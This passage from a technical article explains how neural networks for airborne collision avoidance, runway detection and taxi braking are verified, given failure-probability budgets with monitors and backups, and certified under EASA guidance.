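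Verifying these networks has since become a standard exercise. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* shows customers how to verify them with a commercial library, and the networks are among the benchmarks of VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers. The strongest tools now run on graphics processors and can handle image networks with millions of weights, though usually only for small changes to a single image. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison for air-to-air collision avoidance in which no tool both always gave a definite answer and scaled to large problems.

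Even a complete set of such proofs would cover only single decisions, but a collision depends on a sequence of them, with both aircraft moving in between. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the networks prevent collisions whatever the starting positions. Researchers later found encounters in which the prototype networks steer the aircraft into a collision, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

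### Using the table where the network fails

The proofs are more useful for finding out where the network can be trusted. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, a study by researchers from Airbus, ONERA (the French aerospace research centre) and other organisations, built a hybrid on this idea:

1. Divide the inputs into boxes with points of the table at their corners.
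2. For each box, ask a verifier whether every advisory the network could give there is one that the table gives for that box.
3. Where the verifier can't prove this, keep the table's entries for the box.
4. In flight, check which box the aircraft is in. If the box is on the stored list, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

The researchers tried this for one pair of speeds and $\tau = 0$, which left three continuous inputs and 304,000 boxes. A fast bounding tool checked all of them in about 15 minutes. Exact solvers, including Reluplex, then needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it couldn't decide. The researchers argue that the speeds they chose are usually the worst case. Covering every pair of speeds in the grid would take 121 times as many boxes, so at the same rate the exact solvers would run for eight months or more.

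The network handles nearly all of the boxes, but published figures differ on the exact share. The researchers themselves report that the stored boxes take up about 4 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, this means the network handles more than 99.9% of all the boxes. Christensen and colleagues give 39 to 162 kilobytes for the same work, which would put the share between 97.8% and 99.5%. They also put the hybrid's networks at 122 to 218 megabytes. Pagetti (2023), one of the designers, gave 3 megabytes for networks of this kind, which fits the number of weights much better. Even 218 megabytes would be only about 5% of the original 4 gigabytes.

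The test in step 2 is looser than exact agreement with the table. If the table has "clear of conflict" at one corner of a box and "weak left" at another, the network can give either answer anywhere in that box and still pass. This is reasonable because the table doesn't specify where between the two corners the answer should change. The looser test also helps explain how the network can pass in so many boxes while matching the table at only about 95% of individual points.

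### The 2026 study of safety nets

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied a simpler version, which they call a safety net. Their program runs the trained network on every point of the grid, compares each answer with the reference table, and stores the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point, then uses the stored answer for that point if there is one and runs the network otherwise. The method doesn't need a verifier because the program tries every point.

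Engineers normally hold back some data to test a model on examples it wasn't trained on. Here no examples exist outside the table, so they train and test on all of it and want the close fit that would otherwise be overfitting. A network that fits the table poorly is still usable, but it needs a longer list of exceptions.

The researchers tested the method on two open-source functions modelled on early prototypes of the ACAS X family: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They varied the number of layers, the units per layer and the activation function, and trained each combination five times. Three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Training the network only to pick the best advisory, rather than to reproduce every score, shortened the list of exceptions at least tenfold in the smaller VCAS networks. The last two rows of the table were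 calculated from the published figures.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Grid points in all | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Size of a plain list of answers, one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

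The combined system matches the reference at every grid point. On a desktop workstation, it responded in less than 0.1 milliseconds, within the one second allowed.

Christensen and colleagues describe the memory saving as almost a factor of 1,000 for HCAS and somewhat more than 10 for VCAS, but they compare both with the 4-gigabyte table for the full ACAS Xu. HCAS is far smaller than the full system because it fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. As the last row shows, a plain list of the right answers would take less memory than either safety net. The researchers estimate that tighter storage would bring VCAS down to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than its plain list. The HCAS networks alone are already larger than the plain list for HCAS.

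The method might still be worth using at full scale. The researchers estimate that each part of a full ACAS Xu would have 1.2 billion grid points, too many to store as a plain list in 512 megabytes. They warn that a safety net for the full system would be considerably larger than the ones they built, whose sizes they report only to demonstrate the method.

They also state that the method applies only if every point has a trusted reference and a finite grid can represent the inputs meaningfully. The system must also detect situations outside the grid, which is easy with range checks, and something else must handle them.

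The guarantee holds only at the grid points, and inputs between them are rounded to the nearest point. The HCAS grid has a point every 9 degrees of direction, so rounding can be off by 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 9,000 feet away, that is a position error of about 700 feet. The original tables handle the gaps more carefully by interpolating between points, as does the hybrid from Airbus and ONERA, which proves its property for whole boxes of inputs. Agreement with the table also does not show that the table is right or that a remote pilot will follow the advisory in time.

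Boniol and colleagues question whether a network is needed here. They compress the tables with binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that merge identical branches. Neighbouring situations usually have the same answer, so a table with nearly 90 million entries shrank to a diagram with 483,638 nodes. The diagram gives exactly the table's advisory at every point and contains no machine learning, but it drops the costs, so it can't interpolate between them. They also criticise hybrids because the stored pieces of table cancel part of the compression and complicate the design. Their argument seems right for ACAS Xu, because a designer who has an exact table that compresses well has little reason to accept a network's errors and then correct them.

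### Why a camera image is different

The landing network meets neither condition for a safety net. First, it has too many inputs to divide into boxes. Splitting the range of each input once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs. The 224-by-224-pixel colour crop that Valentin and colleagues use contains 150,528 numbers, so the same split would give a number of boxes more than 45,000 digits long, and nearly all of the boxes would contain only meaningless noise. Second, there is no trusted reference, because nobody can list every valid view of a runway with the correct positions of its corners.

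Researchers have had to prove something narrower. They take one picture $x_0$ and show that small changes to its pixels barely move the answer:

$$\text{if } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i, \text{ then } \|f(x) - f(x_0)\| \le \delta$$

Such proofs exist for runway detectors. They rule out the danger that camera noise too faint to see could shift the estimate across the airfield. But $\varepsilon$ is usually only a few brightness levels out of 256, which is too small to cover many ordinary changes in the picture. Haze or a shadow can change a pixel by dozens of levels, and if the aircraft moves a few feet sideways, some pixels change from dark tarmac to white paint. The proof also compares the network's answers only with its own answer to $x_0$. If the network has mistaken a taxiway for the runway in $x_0$, the proof shows that it will keep making that mistake when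 the picture is slightly noisy.

Another method puts a model of the camera in front of the network, so that the inputs become the aircraft's position and heading. These are few enough for a verifier to split their ranges into small regions and check each one. Researchers have tried this on taxiing and landing networks, and the proof can cover a whole stretch of a landing approach. It holds only for images that the camera model can produce, so it doesn't cover low sun or wet tarmac if the model leaves them out.

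Valentin and colleagues conclude that formal methods often need strong assumptions and scale poorly to problems with many inputs, and they focus on checks that run in flight. Before flight, they see more promise in programs that treat the whole system as a black box and search simulated approaches for failures. The safety case for ACAS X used such a search. This kind of search can find failures and estimate how often they occur, but it can't prove that none are left.

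Proofs are still practical for the rest of the landing system. The software that turns four corners into a position has only eight inputs, and geometry gives the correct output. An engineer could try to prove that if every corner is within 1 pixel of its true location, the calculated position is within a specified number of feet of the true position. Monitors and testing would still have to cover the hard part, which is whether the corners are right.

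### From the trained model to the code on board

Engineers usually check a trained model on a desktop computer, but the aircraft runs different code on a different processor. Because computers round numbers, even the order of additions can change the result. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

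Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a study from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, ask how close the two versions have to be. Let $f$ be the true answer, $\hat{f}_1$ the trained model and $\hat{f}_2$ the code on board. The largest errors over a set of test inputs then satisfy

$$\max |f - \hat{f}_2| \le \max |f - \hat{f}_1| + \max |\hat{f}_1 - \hat{f}_2|$$

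If the requirement allows corner errors of up to 3 pixels and the trained model's worst error is 2.6, the code on board may differ from the model by up to 0.4. The engineers only have to show that the code stays within that limit, and needn't repeat all the earlier tests. If the model's worst error were already 3 pixels, the code would have to reproduce the model exactly.

How closely the code on board matches the model depends on how much the model's written description specifies. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. The first contains only the mathematics, the second adds the number formats, and the third adds the order of every operation. The fourth also specifies how each operation runs on the hardware, so that the code and the model give bit-for-bit identical results, but it ties the model to one processor and compiler. They report that the code can keep the model's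 verified properties even when it uses less precise numbers.

Their comparison covers only the test inputs, and small differences matter most where two answers are nearly tied. Suppose the network in a safety net, running on the workstation, correctly rates "weak left" just above "clear of conflict" at some grid point. The program then stores no exception for that point. If rounding on the aircraft's processor reverses the two ratings, the system gives the wrong advisory and no table entry corrects it. Engineers therefore have to check every grid point with the code and processor that will fly, or prove that the workstation and aircraft versions give identical results.

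## Calculating whether the whole system is safe enough

Certification targets apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, so good test results for the landing network are not enough to establish safety. The engineer has to combine the network's error rate with the probability that the monitor misses an error and that the backup fails. Paul and colleagues likewise argue that analysing a model in isolation is not sufficient, and that a safety argument has to connect the model's accuracy, robustness and data to system-level hazards.

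Pai explains that for conventional systems, engineers assign failure probabilities only to hardware and rely on the development assurance level to keep design mistakes out of the software. Developers expect a neural network to be wrong some of the time, so Pai anticipates that authorities will require failure probabilities for learned components as well as assurance levels.

A frozen network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same picture, so the chance lies in which pictures it receives. Pai defines the failure probability as

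$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\, P(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$ in service, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network's answer to $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The result therefore depends on where and when the aircraft flies. If a network fails only at one airport in low winter sun, its failure probability is zero for an airline that never goes there and could be unacceptable for an airline based there.

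### From pictures to flight hours

Suppose tests show that the landing network is right in 99.9% of pictures, and it receives ten pictures per second, or about 810 per approach. That accuracy could mean that the network gets a single picture wrong on most approaches, which would barely move the aircraft, or that it is right throughout 999 approaches and wrong throughout the next one.

Errors come in runs, because haze or glare that spoils one picture usually spoils the next as well. In the landing example, a drift needs about 3 seconds, or 30 pictures, to carry the aircraft 25 feet off the centreline. If errors were independent, the chance that 30 given pictures are all wrong would be $0.001^{30}$, or $10^{-90}$, so an engineer who assumed independence would miss the danger. The engineer should count approaches that contain a lasting error rather than individual wrong pictures.

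Only some lasting errors are dangerous, since a small one may leave the wheels well inside the runway's edges. The rate of dangerous errors per flight hour is

$$\lambda = \frac{N \, p \, s}{T}$$

where $N$ is the number of approaches per flight, $p$ is the probability that an approach contains a lasting error, $s$ is the share of those errors that would cause an accident if nothing intervened, and $T$ is the length of the flight in hours. If the network is wrong throughout one approach in 1,000, one in five of those errors is dangerous, and each two-hour flight has one approach, the rate is one in 10,000 flight hours.

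Dividing by $T$ spreads the risk over the whole flight, although the network guides the aircraft for only about 81 seconds. The same network on ten-hour flights would have a rate of one in 50,000 hours, even though each landing would be just as dangerous, so it makes sense to state the risk per landing as well.

### What the monitor and backup have to achieve

If these errors would destroy the aircraft, the target is one per billion flight hours. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) repeats a common explanation of this figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, a rate of one per billion hours for each condition adds up to about one accident in the fleet's lifetime.

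With a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, the monitor and backup may fail on at most this share of the errors:

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-4}} = 10^{-5}$$

That is one in 100,000. Both have to work, so if the monitor misses a share $q_m$ of the errors and the backup fails on a share $q_b$ of the rest, the requirement is

$$q_m + (1 - q_m)\, q_b \le 10^{-5}$$

A good backup cannot make up for a poor monitor. If the monitor missed 8% of dangerous errors, as the RAIM-style test did at one setting in the earlier example, the accident rate would be 8,000 times the target even with a perfect go-around. The calculation also assumes that the monitor and backup fail independently of the network. If they fail more often in the conditions that mislead the network, the engineer has to use their failure rates in those conditions instead of their average rates.

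The next step is to find how much testing would support each number. By the formula used earlier for trials with surprised pilots, showing a failure probability below $p$ at 95% confidence takes about this many independent trials without a failure:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| What the engineer wants to show | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| The network makes at most one dangerous error in 5,000 landings (one in 10,000 hours) | 15,000 approaches |
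| The monitor and backup fail on at most one dangerous error in 100,000 | 300,000 dangerous errors |
| The whole system causes at most one accident in a billion hours | 3 billion flight hours |

A single failure during the trials would raise each number by more than half. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly 3 billion hours.

With 100 simulators, the 300,000 trials could take about six days if each simulated approach took three minutes. But each trial has to begin with a dangerous error by the network, and waiting for 300,000 of them to occur naturally would take 3 billion flight hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. Engineers therefore have to create the errors artificially, and the accuracy of the result depends on how closely these resemble the network's real errors.

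### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to avoid part of this problem. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no mistakes. The system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs shutting down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

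For a complex channel A and a simple channel B, their bound is

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect depends on its design and does not change from one demand to the next. So, once we know the probability that A fails on a demand and the probability that B is imperfect, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail this time, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

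The calculation is harder for two channels that both fail occasionally. The probability that both fail on the same demand is then

$$p_A\, p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where $p_B$ is now B's own failure probability and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ describe how likely each channel is to fail on different demands. If fog makes the task harder for both, the covariance is positive, and engineers rarely have any way to measure it. The bound doesn't need it. A monitor with a weakness in fog already counts as imperfect, and the bound gives an imperfect monitor no credit at all.

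Sizewell B has a safe state, and an airliner at 100 feet does not. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the argument to a monitor that checks a continuously operating function:

$$\text{rate of undetected failures} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_B$$

$F_A$ is the rate at which the function fails dangerously, and $P_B$ is the assessors' probability that the monitor is imperfect. $M_1$ is the rate of undetected failures caused by anything the function and monitor share, such as a sensor. The formula covers only detection, so the engineer still has to add the backup's failures.

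They consider a $P_B$ between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel. With the landing network's rate of one in 10,000 hours, the lowest value gives one undetected failure in 100 million hours. That would meet the target for a hazardous failure condition but miss the target for a catastrophic one by a factor of ten. To meet the catastrophic target, the network would have to make at most one dangerous error in 50,000 landings. Showing this would take 150,000 failure-free approaches. Even then, the total would leave no allowance for $M_1$ or the backup.

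Much of this calculation depends on judgement. Testing can't prove that the monitor is perfect, though a single failure would disprove it, so assessors have to infer $P_B$ from the monitor's simplicity, its proofs and its test record. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. An assessor's beliefs about the two channels may also be linked, because seeing the network fail could make them doubt that the engineers understood the monitor's requirements.

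For systems like Sizewell B, their answer is to put these shared doubts into a separate term $C$:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + P_A \times P_B$$

In their example, $C$ is one in 100,000, $P_A$ is one in 1,000 and $P_B$ is one in 100, which gives a total of 2 in 100,000. Half of that total comes from $C$, and improving either channel would not reduce that half. They argue that a well-designed aircraft monitor can avoid this limit because it checks something quite different from what the main function computes, so only $M_1$ remains. That seems optimistic for a landing system in which the network's labels and the monitor rely on the same survey of the runway.

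In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) developed an alternative that does not require the assessors' beliefs to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands, but the remaining 15% doubt is large for a system that carries passengers.

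Perfection also means only that the monitor performs its check correctly, and the check may be poor. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays temporarily went blank. A monitor had reset part of the electronics because it treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor contained no machine learning and worked as its designers had specified.

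The same distinction applies to the landing monitor, because a flawless program that runs the RAIM-style test will still accept errors in which all four runway corners move together. An engineer who used the bound would have to add the share of dangerous errors that the check cannot detect, and measure or justify that share separately.

### Emergency braking during taxiing

The most complete published derivation is for the emergency-braking system described earlier, which looks for "no entry" signs during taxiing. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presents the original assessment. Pai revised it in 2025 to derive the performance the network needs.

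Neither of the system's outputs is safe by default. A missed sign can let the aircraft enter a runway in use, and needless braking can stop it on such a runway or throw an unbelted cabin attendant off balance. By contrast, an unnecessary reactor shutdown leaves the reactor in a safe state.

Pai considers only the alert to the crew and leaves automatic braking out of scope. The derivation runs as follows:

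1. A lost or wrong alert counts as minor, so the target is one in 1,000 flight hours.
2. The fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, gives missed signs an allowance of 4 in 10,000 flights. This is a tenth of what the target permits over an average four-hour flight.
3. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so the allowance for each sign is 2 in 10,000.
4. The network examines 12 pictures as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.
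5. If $p$ is the probability of failing on one picture and the pictures are independent, then

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

6. This equals 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000.

A network that misses one picture in ten is accurate enough for a system that is allowed to miss one sign in 5,000. Pai reports that the 2024 assessment was more lenient. It used a Poisson distribution, allowed the network to miss 19% of pictures and required only five detections. With those figures, Pai's formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the allowed rate.

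Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can be missing because the network hasn't recognised the sign, even when every component is running normally. The revised tree departs from normal practice by including this insufficient performance alongside random hardware failures.

To check the 10% figure, Pai calculates how many test pictures would show the network's true error rate to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

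$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The test needs 26,393 independent pictures if the tolerance is 1.2 percentage points (half the gap between 10% and 12.4%) and the probability $\delta$ of a larger error in the estimate is one in 1,000. Twelve pictures of the same sign from the same taxi run are not independent. If each encounter with a sign supplied one picture and each flight passed two signs, the manufacturer would need about 13,200 flights.

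The formula in step 5 also assumes independence, and Pai acknowledges that successive pictures violate this assumption. Suppose, for example, that glare or dirt affects one sign in 100, and the network misses 70% of the pictures of those signs and 9.4% of the pictures of other signs. Its average miss rate is still 10%, so it meets the requirement for pictures. But it would fail to confirm about one sign in 113, which is 44 times the allowance.

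Pai responds that engineers may use the formula to set requirements but not to verify them. For verification, they have to test the network on real sequences of pictures, including against the original allowance of 2 missed signs in 10,000. Showing directly that the network meets this allowance takes about 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign. This is the more trustworthy test, and the requirement for single pictures is best treated as a target for developers.

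Assuming independence also makes a stricter safety target look easy to meet. In the runway-sign work, Dmitriev and colleagues assigned level C to the version that can brake automatically, where the usual target is 100 times stricter. If everything else in the derivation stayed the same, the formula would only require the network's miss rate per picture to fall from 12.4% to about 6.2%, but demonstrating the stricter target directly would take 100 times as many encounters, or about 1.5 million.

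The derivation sets no limit on false alerts, because Pai assumes that the scene contains no objects that resemble the sign. He notes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The next table includes false alerts. Its figures assume that the network misses the sign in 10% of pictures that contain one and reports a sign in 10% of pictures that don't, that errors are independent, and that a ten-minute taxi contains 500 separate groups of 12 pictures.

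| Detections needed out of 12 | Signs missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 in a million | About 2 per taxi |
| 6 | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in every 4 taxis |
| 7 | 5 in 10,000 (over the allowance) | 1 in every 40 taxis |

With these error rates, no threshold is good enough for automatic braking. Requiring six detections meets the allowance for missed signs but would stop the aircraft unnecessarily on about a quarter of taxi runs. The network therefore needs a separate, much stricter limit on false detections, and the hazard analysis has to set that limit.

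### How the calculation can mislead

Even a test with enough trials can give the wrong error rate if its conditions differ from those in service. Suppose the landing network makes a dangerous error on one approach in 100 in low sun and one in 100,000 otherwise. If 1% of the test approaches have low sun but 5% of an airline's approaches do, the airline's error rate will be nearly five times the rate measured in the test. Littlewood and Rushby accept a random test as statistically valid only if it selects each case as often as it occurs in service and the testers can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Agogino and colleagues similarly require data that are representative, relevant, complete and accurate, but they do not specify how much evidence is enough.

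A single cause can make both the main function and its monitor fail. In an example that didn't involve machine learning, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

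Multiplying the failure probabilities of the fuel computers and the monitor in a fault tree would have greatly underestimated the risk, because the same mistaken test of the computers' health disabled both. If ice, a wrong runway coordinate or another common fault defeats both the landing network and its monitor once in 10 million flight hours, the accident rate is at least 100 times the target for catastrophic failures, however good each component is in other conditions.

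The calculation can also give the pilot too much credit for correcting errors. Alves and colleagues say current safety assurance relies on transferring authority from the automation to a human. Suppose a fault tree assumes that the pilot fails to correct one dangerous error in 100. If 20% of the errors begin when the aircraft is too low for any pilot to respond in time, and the assumption holds for the rest, the pilot fails to correct about 21 in 100. The calculated risk is then too low by a factor of 21. The engineer should split the errors by height and give the pilot no credit where the response time exceeds the time left.

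The braking example contains a subtler version of this problem. A missed sign is rated minor because the pilot is assumed to be watching, but the alert is meant for moments when the pilot is distracted. The rating can still be reasonable, since most pilots are attentive most of the time. But an engineer who has lowered the severity because of the pilot's attention must not count that attention again as a probability in the fault tree.

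Needless interventions are the easiest risk to leave out, because no component has to miss anything for one to occur. Littlewood and Rushby include them by adding a second term to the total:

$$\text{risk per hour} \le c_1 (M_1 + F_A P_{B1}) + c_2 (M_2 + F_{B2} P_{B2})$$

The first bracket is the bound on undetected failures, and $c_1$ is the harm from each. The second bracket is the rate of needless interventions, and $c_2$ is the harm from each. $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor is capable of raising a false alarm, $F_{B2}$ is how often it would do so in that case, and $M_2$ covers false alarms caused by shared parts.

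The landing monitor raises a false alarm on one approach in 1,000, and each false alarm leads to a needless go-around. If one go-around in a million ended in a fatal accident (a figure chosen for illustration), these go-arounds would cause one accident in 2 billion flight hours, which is half the rate allowed by the catastrophic target. A more sensitive monitor with ten times as many false alarms would cause accidents at five times the allowed rate, even if it caught every error the network made.

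## Getting the design certified

A risk calculation counts towards approval only if the authority accepts the method behind it, and no authority has yet published a complete set of accepted methods for machine learning in aircraft. A company can still get a design approved, because the existing rules mostly state what a system must achieve without prescribing a method.

### How approval works without a dedicated rule

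The central safety rule for airliner systems is paragraph 25.1309, which is worded similarly in Europe and the United States. It requires that catastrophic failure conditions be extremely improbable and that no single failure cause one. The rule applies to any technology, so an authority would almost certainly reject a landing system in which one wrong output from the network is enough to send the aircraft off the runway, even if such outputs are rare.

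Where the rules don't adequately cover a new feature, the authority writes a special condition, which is a binding requirement for that one project. The applicant and the authority also agree on a means of compliance, the method for showing that the design meets a requirement. EASA records these discussions in certification review items, and the FAA records them in issue papers. For the landing network, the layers might look like this:

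1. Rule: no single failure may cause a catastrophe.
2. Special condition: the system must detect pictures outside the network's operational design domain and keep the aircraft safe.
3. Means of compliance: run an agreed number of approaches in haze, in low sun and with a dirty camera window, at airports that do not appear in the training data.
4. Evidence: the results, with records of how the engineers obtained them.

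According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that the agency had already worked on several AI certification projects, including updates to special conditions for large aeroplanes. EASA intends its 2024 concept paper to be used in review items. The concept paper is not binding by itself, but an applicant who agrees to its objectives in a review item will have to meet them.

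The drawback is that applicants negotiate the terms separately for each project. Much of the correspondence stays confidential, so a second applicant can't easily learn what the first one had to show. A manufacturer that wants approval on both sides of the Atlantic may also have to produce different evidence for each authority.

### What to settle before freezing the design

EASA recommends early, non-binding technical talks to avoid late surprises. It suggests that authorities ask about the function, its limits, the human's role, the data and in-service monitoring before discussing detailed approval routes. Many of the answers affect the aircraft's hardware, so the applicant needs them before freezing the design.

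| What to settle | Why a late answer is expensive |
|---|---|
| Whether the network informs the pilot or steers the aircraft | The hazard table and the whole evidence plan depend on it |
| Severity and assurance level | Engineers can't recreate missing records for data they have already collected |
| Limits of the operational design domain | A new limit may need a new sensor or another season of pictures |
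| The lowest height at which the pilot counts as a safeguard | If the authority sets it higher, the aircraft may need an automatic go-around |
| What the monitor compares the network with | A second position source may need its own antenna and receiver |
| Test approaches and statistical method | Pictures that have influenced the design no longer give an independent test |
| What the aircraft records in service | Recording needs storage, wiring and a way to get the data off the aircraft |
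| How much re-approval a retrained network needs | Without an agreed answer, every improvement may reopen the project |

The assurance level is probably the most likely thing to stop a landing project. EASA initially excludes trained items at levels A and B. It also allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside an "AI/ML constituent", which is the trained model packaged with the conventional software that prepares its input and processes its output. Designers therefore can't justify a lower level for one part of the constituent by adding an independent second part.

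It is less clear whether a monitor outside the constituent can lower the level of the whole constituent, since EASA has the applicant allocate levels from the system down to the constituent. If it can, a landing network behind an assured monitor might be assigned level C. Otherwise, the network stays at level A, which EASA will not accept for now. Even the display-only version may be too critical, because EASA assumed failure conditions up to hazardous for it, and hazardous conditions normally lead to level B. An applicant could propose a narrower use, such as clear daylight only, and argue that a wrong display would then be a major rather than hazardous failure condition.

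The statistical method also needs agreement. EASA wants the measured performance to give a conservative estimate of each failure mode's probability, with a margin for the generalisation gap (the difference between a model's error on its development data and its error on new data):

$$E_\text{out} \le E_\text{in} + \text{gap}$$

EASA cautions that these errors are averages. The choice of statistical method can also greatly change the estimated bound. Suppose the landing network completes 15,000 independent test approaches without a dangerous error. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound, then shows with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. The calculation for failure-free trials shows that it is below 0.02%. Both bounds are correct, but the first is far too weak for the landing example's fault tree.

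Coverage of the operational design domain raises a similar problem. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and it suggests dividing the parameters into small multidimensional boxes and checking the data in each. The landing domain defined by Dario and colleagues has six parameters, so dividing each into ten intervals would make a million boxes. Their public dataset had about 7,800 pictures inside the domain, which would leave at least 99% of the boxes empty. Adding haze and sun angle would raise the number of boxes to 100 million. The applicant and the authority have to agree on which parameters matter together, how coarse the boxes may be, and when simulated pictures may fill a gap.

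EASA expects the applicant to decide which data the aircraft must record so that the manufacturer can check its design assumptions in service. At ten uncompressed colour crops per second, an approach from 1,000 feet produces about 122 megabytes, which is a manageable amount to record. But if the cropping software selects the wrong part of the scene, the crops will not show investigators where the runway was, so the aircraft should also record some full pictures.

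A European manufacturer needs approval as a design organisation, and EASA expects it to apply for a significant change to that approval before applying to certify an AI-based product. EASA also uses a risk-based test to decide whether AI tools need qualification. A program that labels the runway corners may not need it if people independently check every label, but probably will if they check only a sample, because the network's training then depends on labels that nobody has verified.

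### Fallback, override and residual risk in EASA's 2024 guidance

In its concept paper, EASA divides the work into four blocks: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. The trustworthiness analysis covers the safety, security and ethics assessments, and the applicant must always complete it in full. The depth of the other three blocks can vary with the system's criticality and AI level.

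EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which sets the expected conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain, which sets them for the learned constituent. Suppose a landing system may operate in light haze, but the operational design domain covers only clear air. In light haze, the constituent still has to deliver the intended behaviour, perhaps by taking the runway's position from another source. In thick fog, which is outside both domains, the system can no longer perform its function, and monitoring, alerts and procedures have to keep the aircraft safe. EASA acknowledges that detecting when inputs cross these boundaries is much harder for images than for a few sensor values.

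Level 2 requires that the pilot be able to override the system. EASA gives the example of a pilot who goes around although the system has decided to continue an automatic landing. The override determines the system's classification, whether or not the pilot has time to use it. At 50 feet the pilot has about two seconds, so the applicant can satisfy the Level 2 definition and still have no credible human safeguard at that height.

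EASA wants the system to diagnose a failure, tell the user about it, propose a solution and help carry it out. Its suggestions include explaining why the failure occurred and when normal service will resume. That would help a crew that loses the landing network in cruise and has an hour to plan. At 100 feet, the crew needs a single instruction, such as "go around", and the diagnosis can wait until the aircraft is climbing.

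In its guidance on residual risk, EASA expects that engineers will not always be able to explain a model fully or meet every learning-assurance objective. Under objective SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the remaining gaps call for an extra layer of protection, based on how well it has met the learning-assurance objectives, any experience in service, and the system's AI level and criticality. Under SRM-02, the applicant provides that protection. EASA suggests monitoring the constituent's output, disconnecting it when necessary and recovering through a conventional backup. Where relevant, the user may also be able to switch the function off to avoid being distracted by wrong outputs.

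EASA allows applicants to use this layer to compensate for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not for an incomplete safety or security assessment. A go-around function can therefore help an applicant who can't explain every output of the landing network, but the applicant must still list "runway placed too close" in the hazard table. The applicant also has to assess the layer itself, including its independence from the network.

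EASA sets separate objectives for security because an attacker can target the learning process. It wants applicants to consider "poisoning", which is altering training data to change the model's behaviour, and "evasion", which is crafting an input that causes a large error. For the landing network, an evasion attack might be a pattern painted near the runway, and a redundant copy of the network would probably offer little protection against it.

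### The proposed rules and the draft third issue

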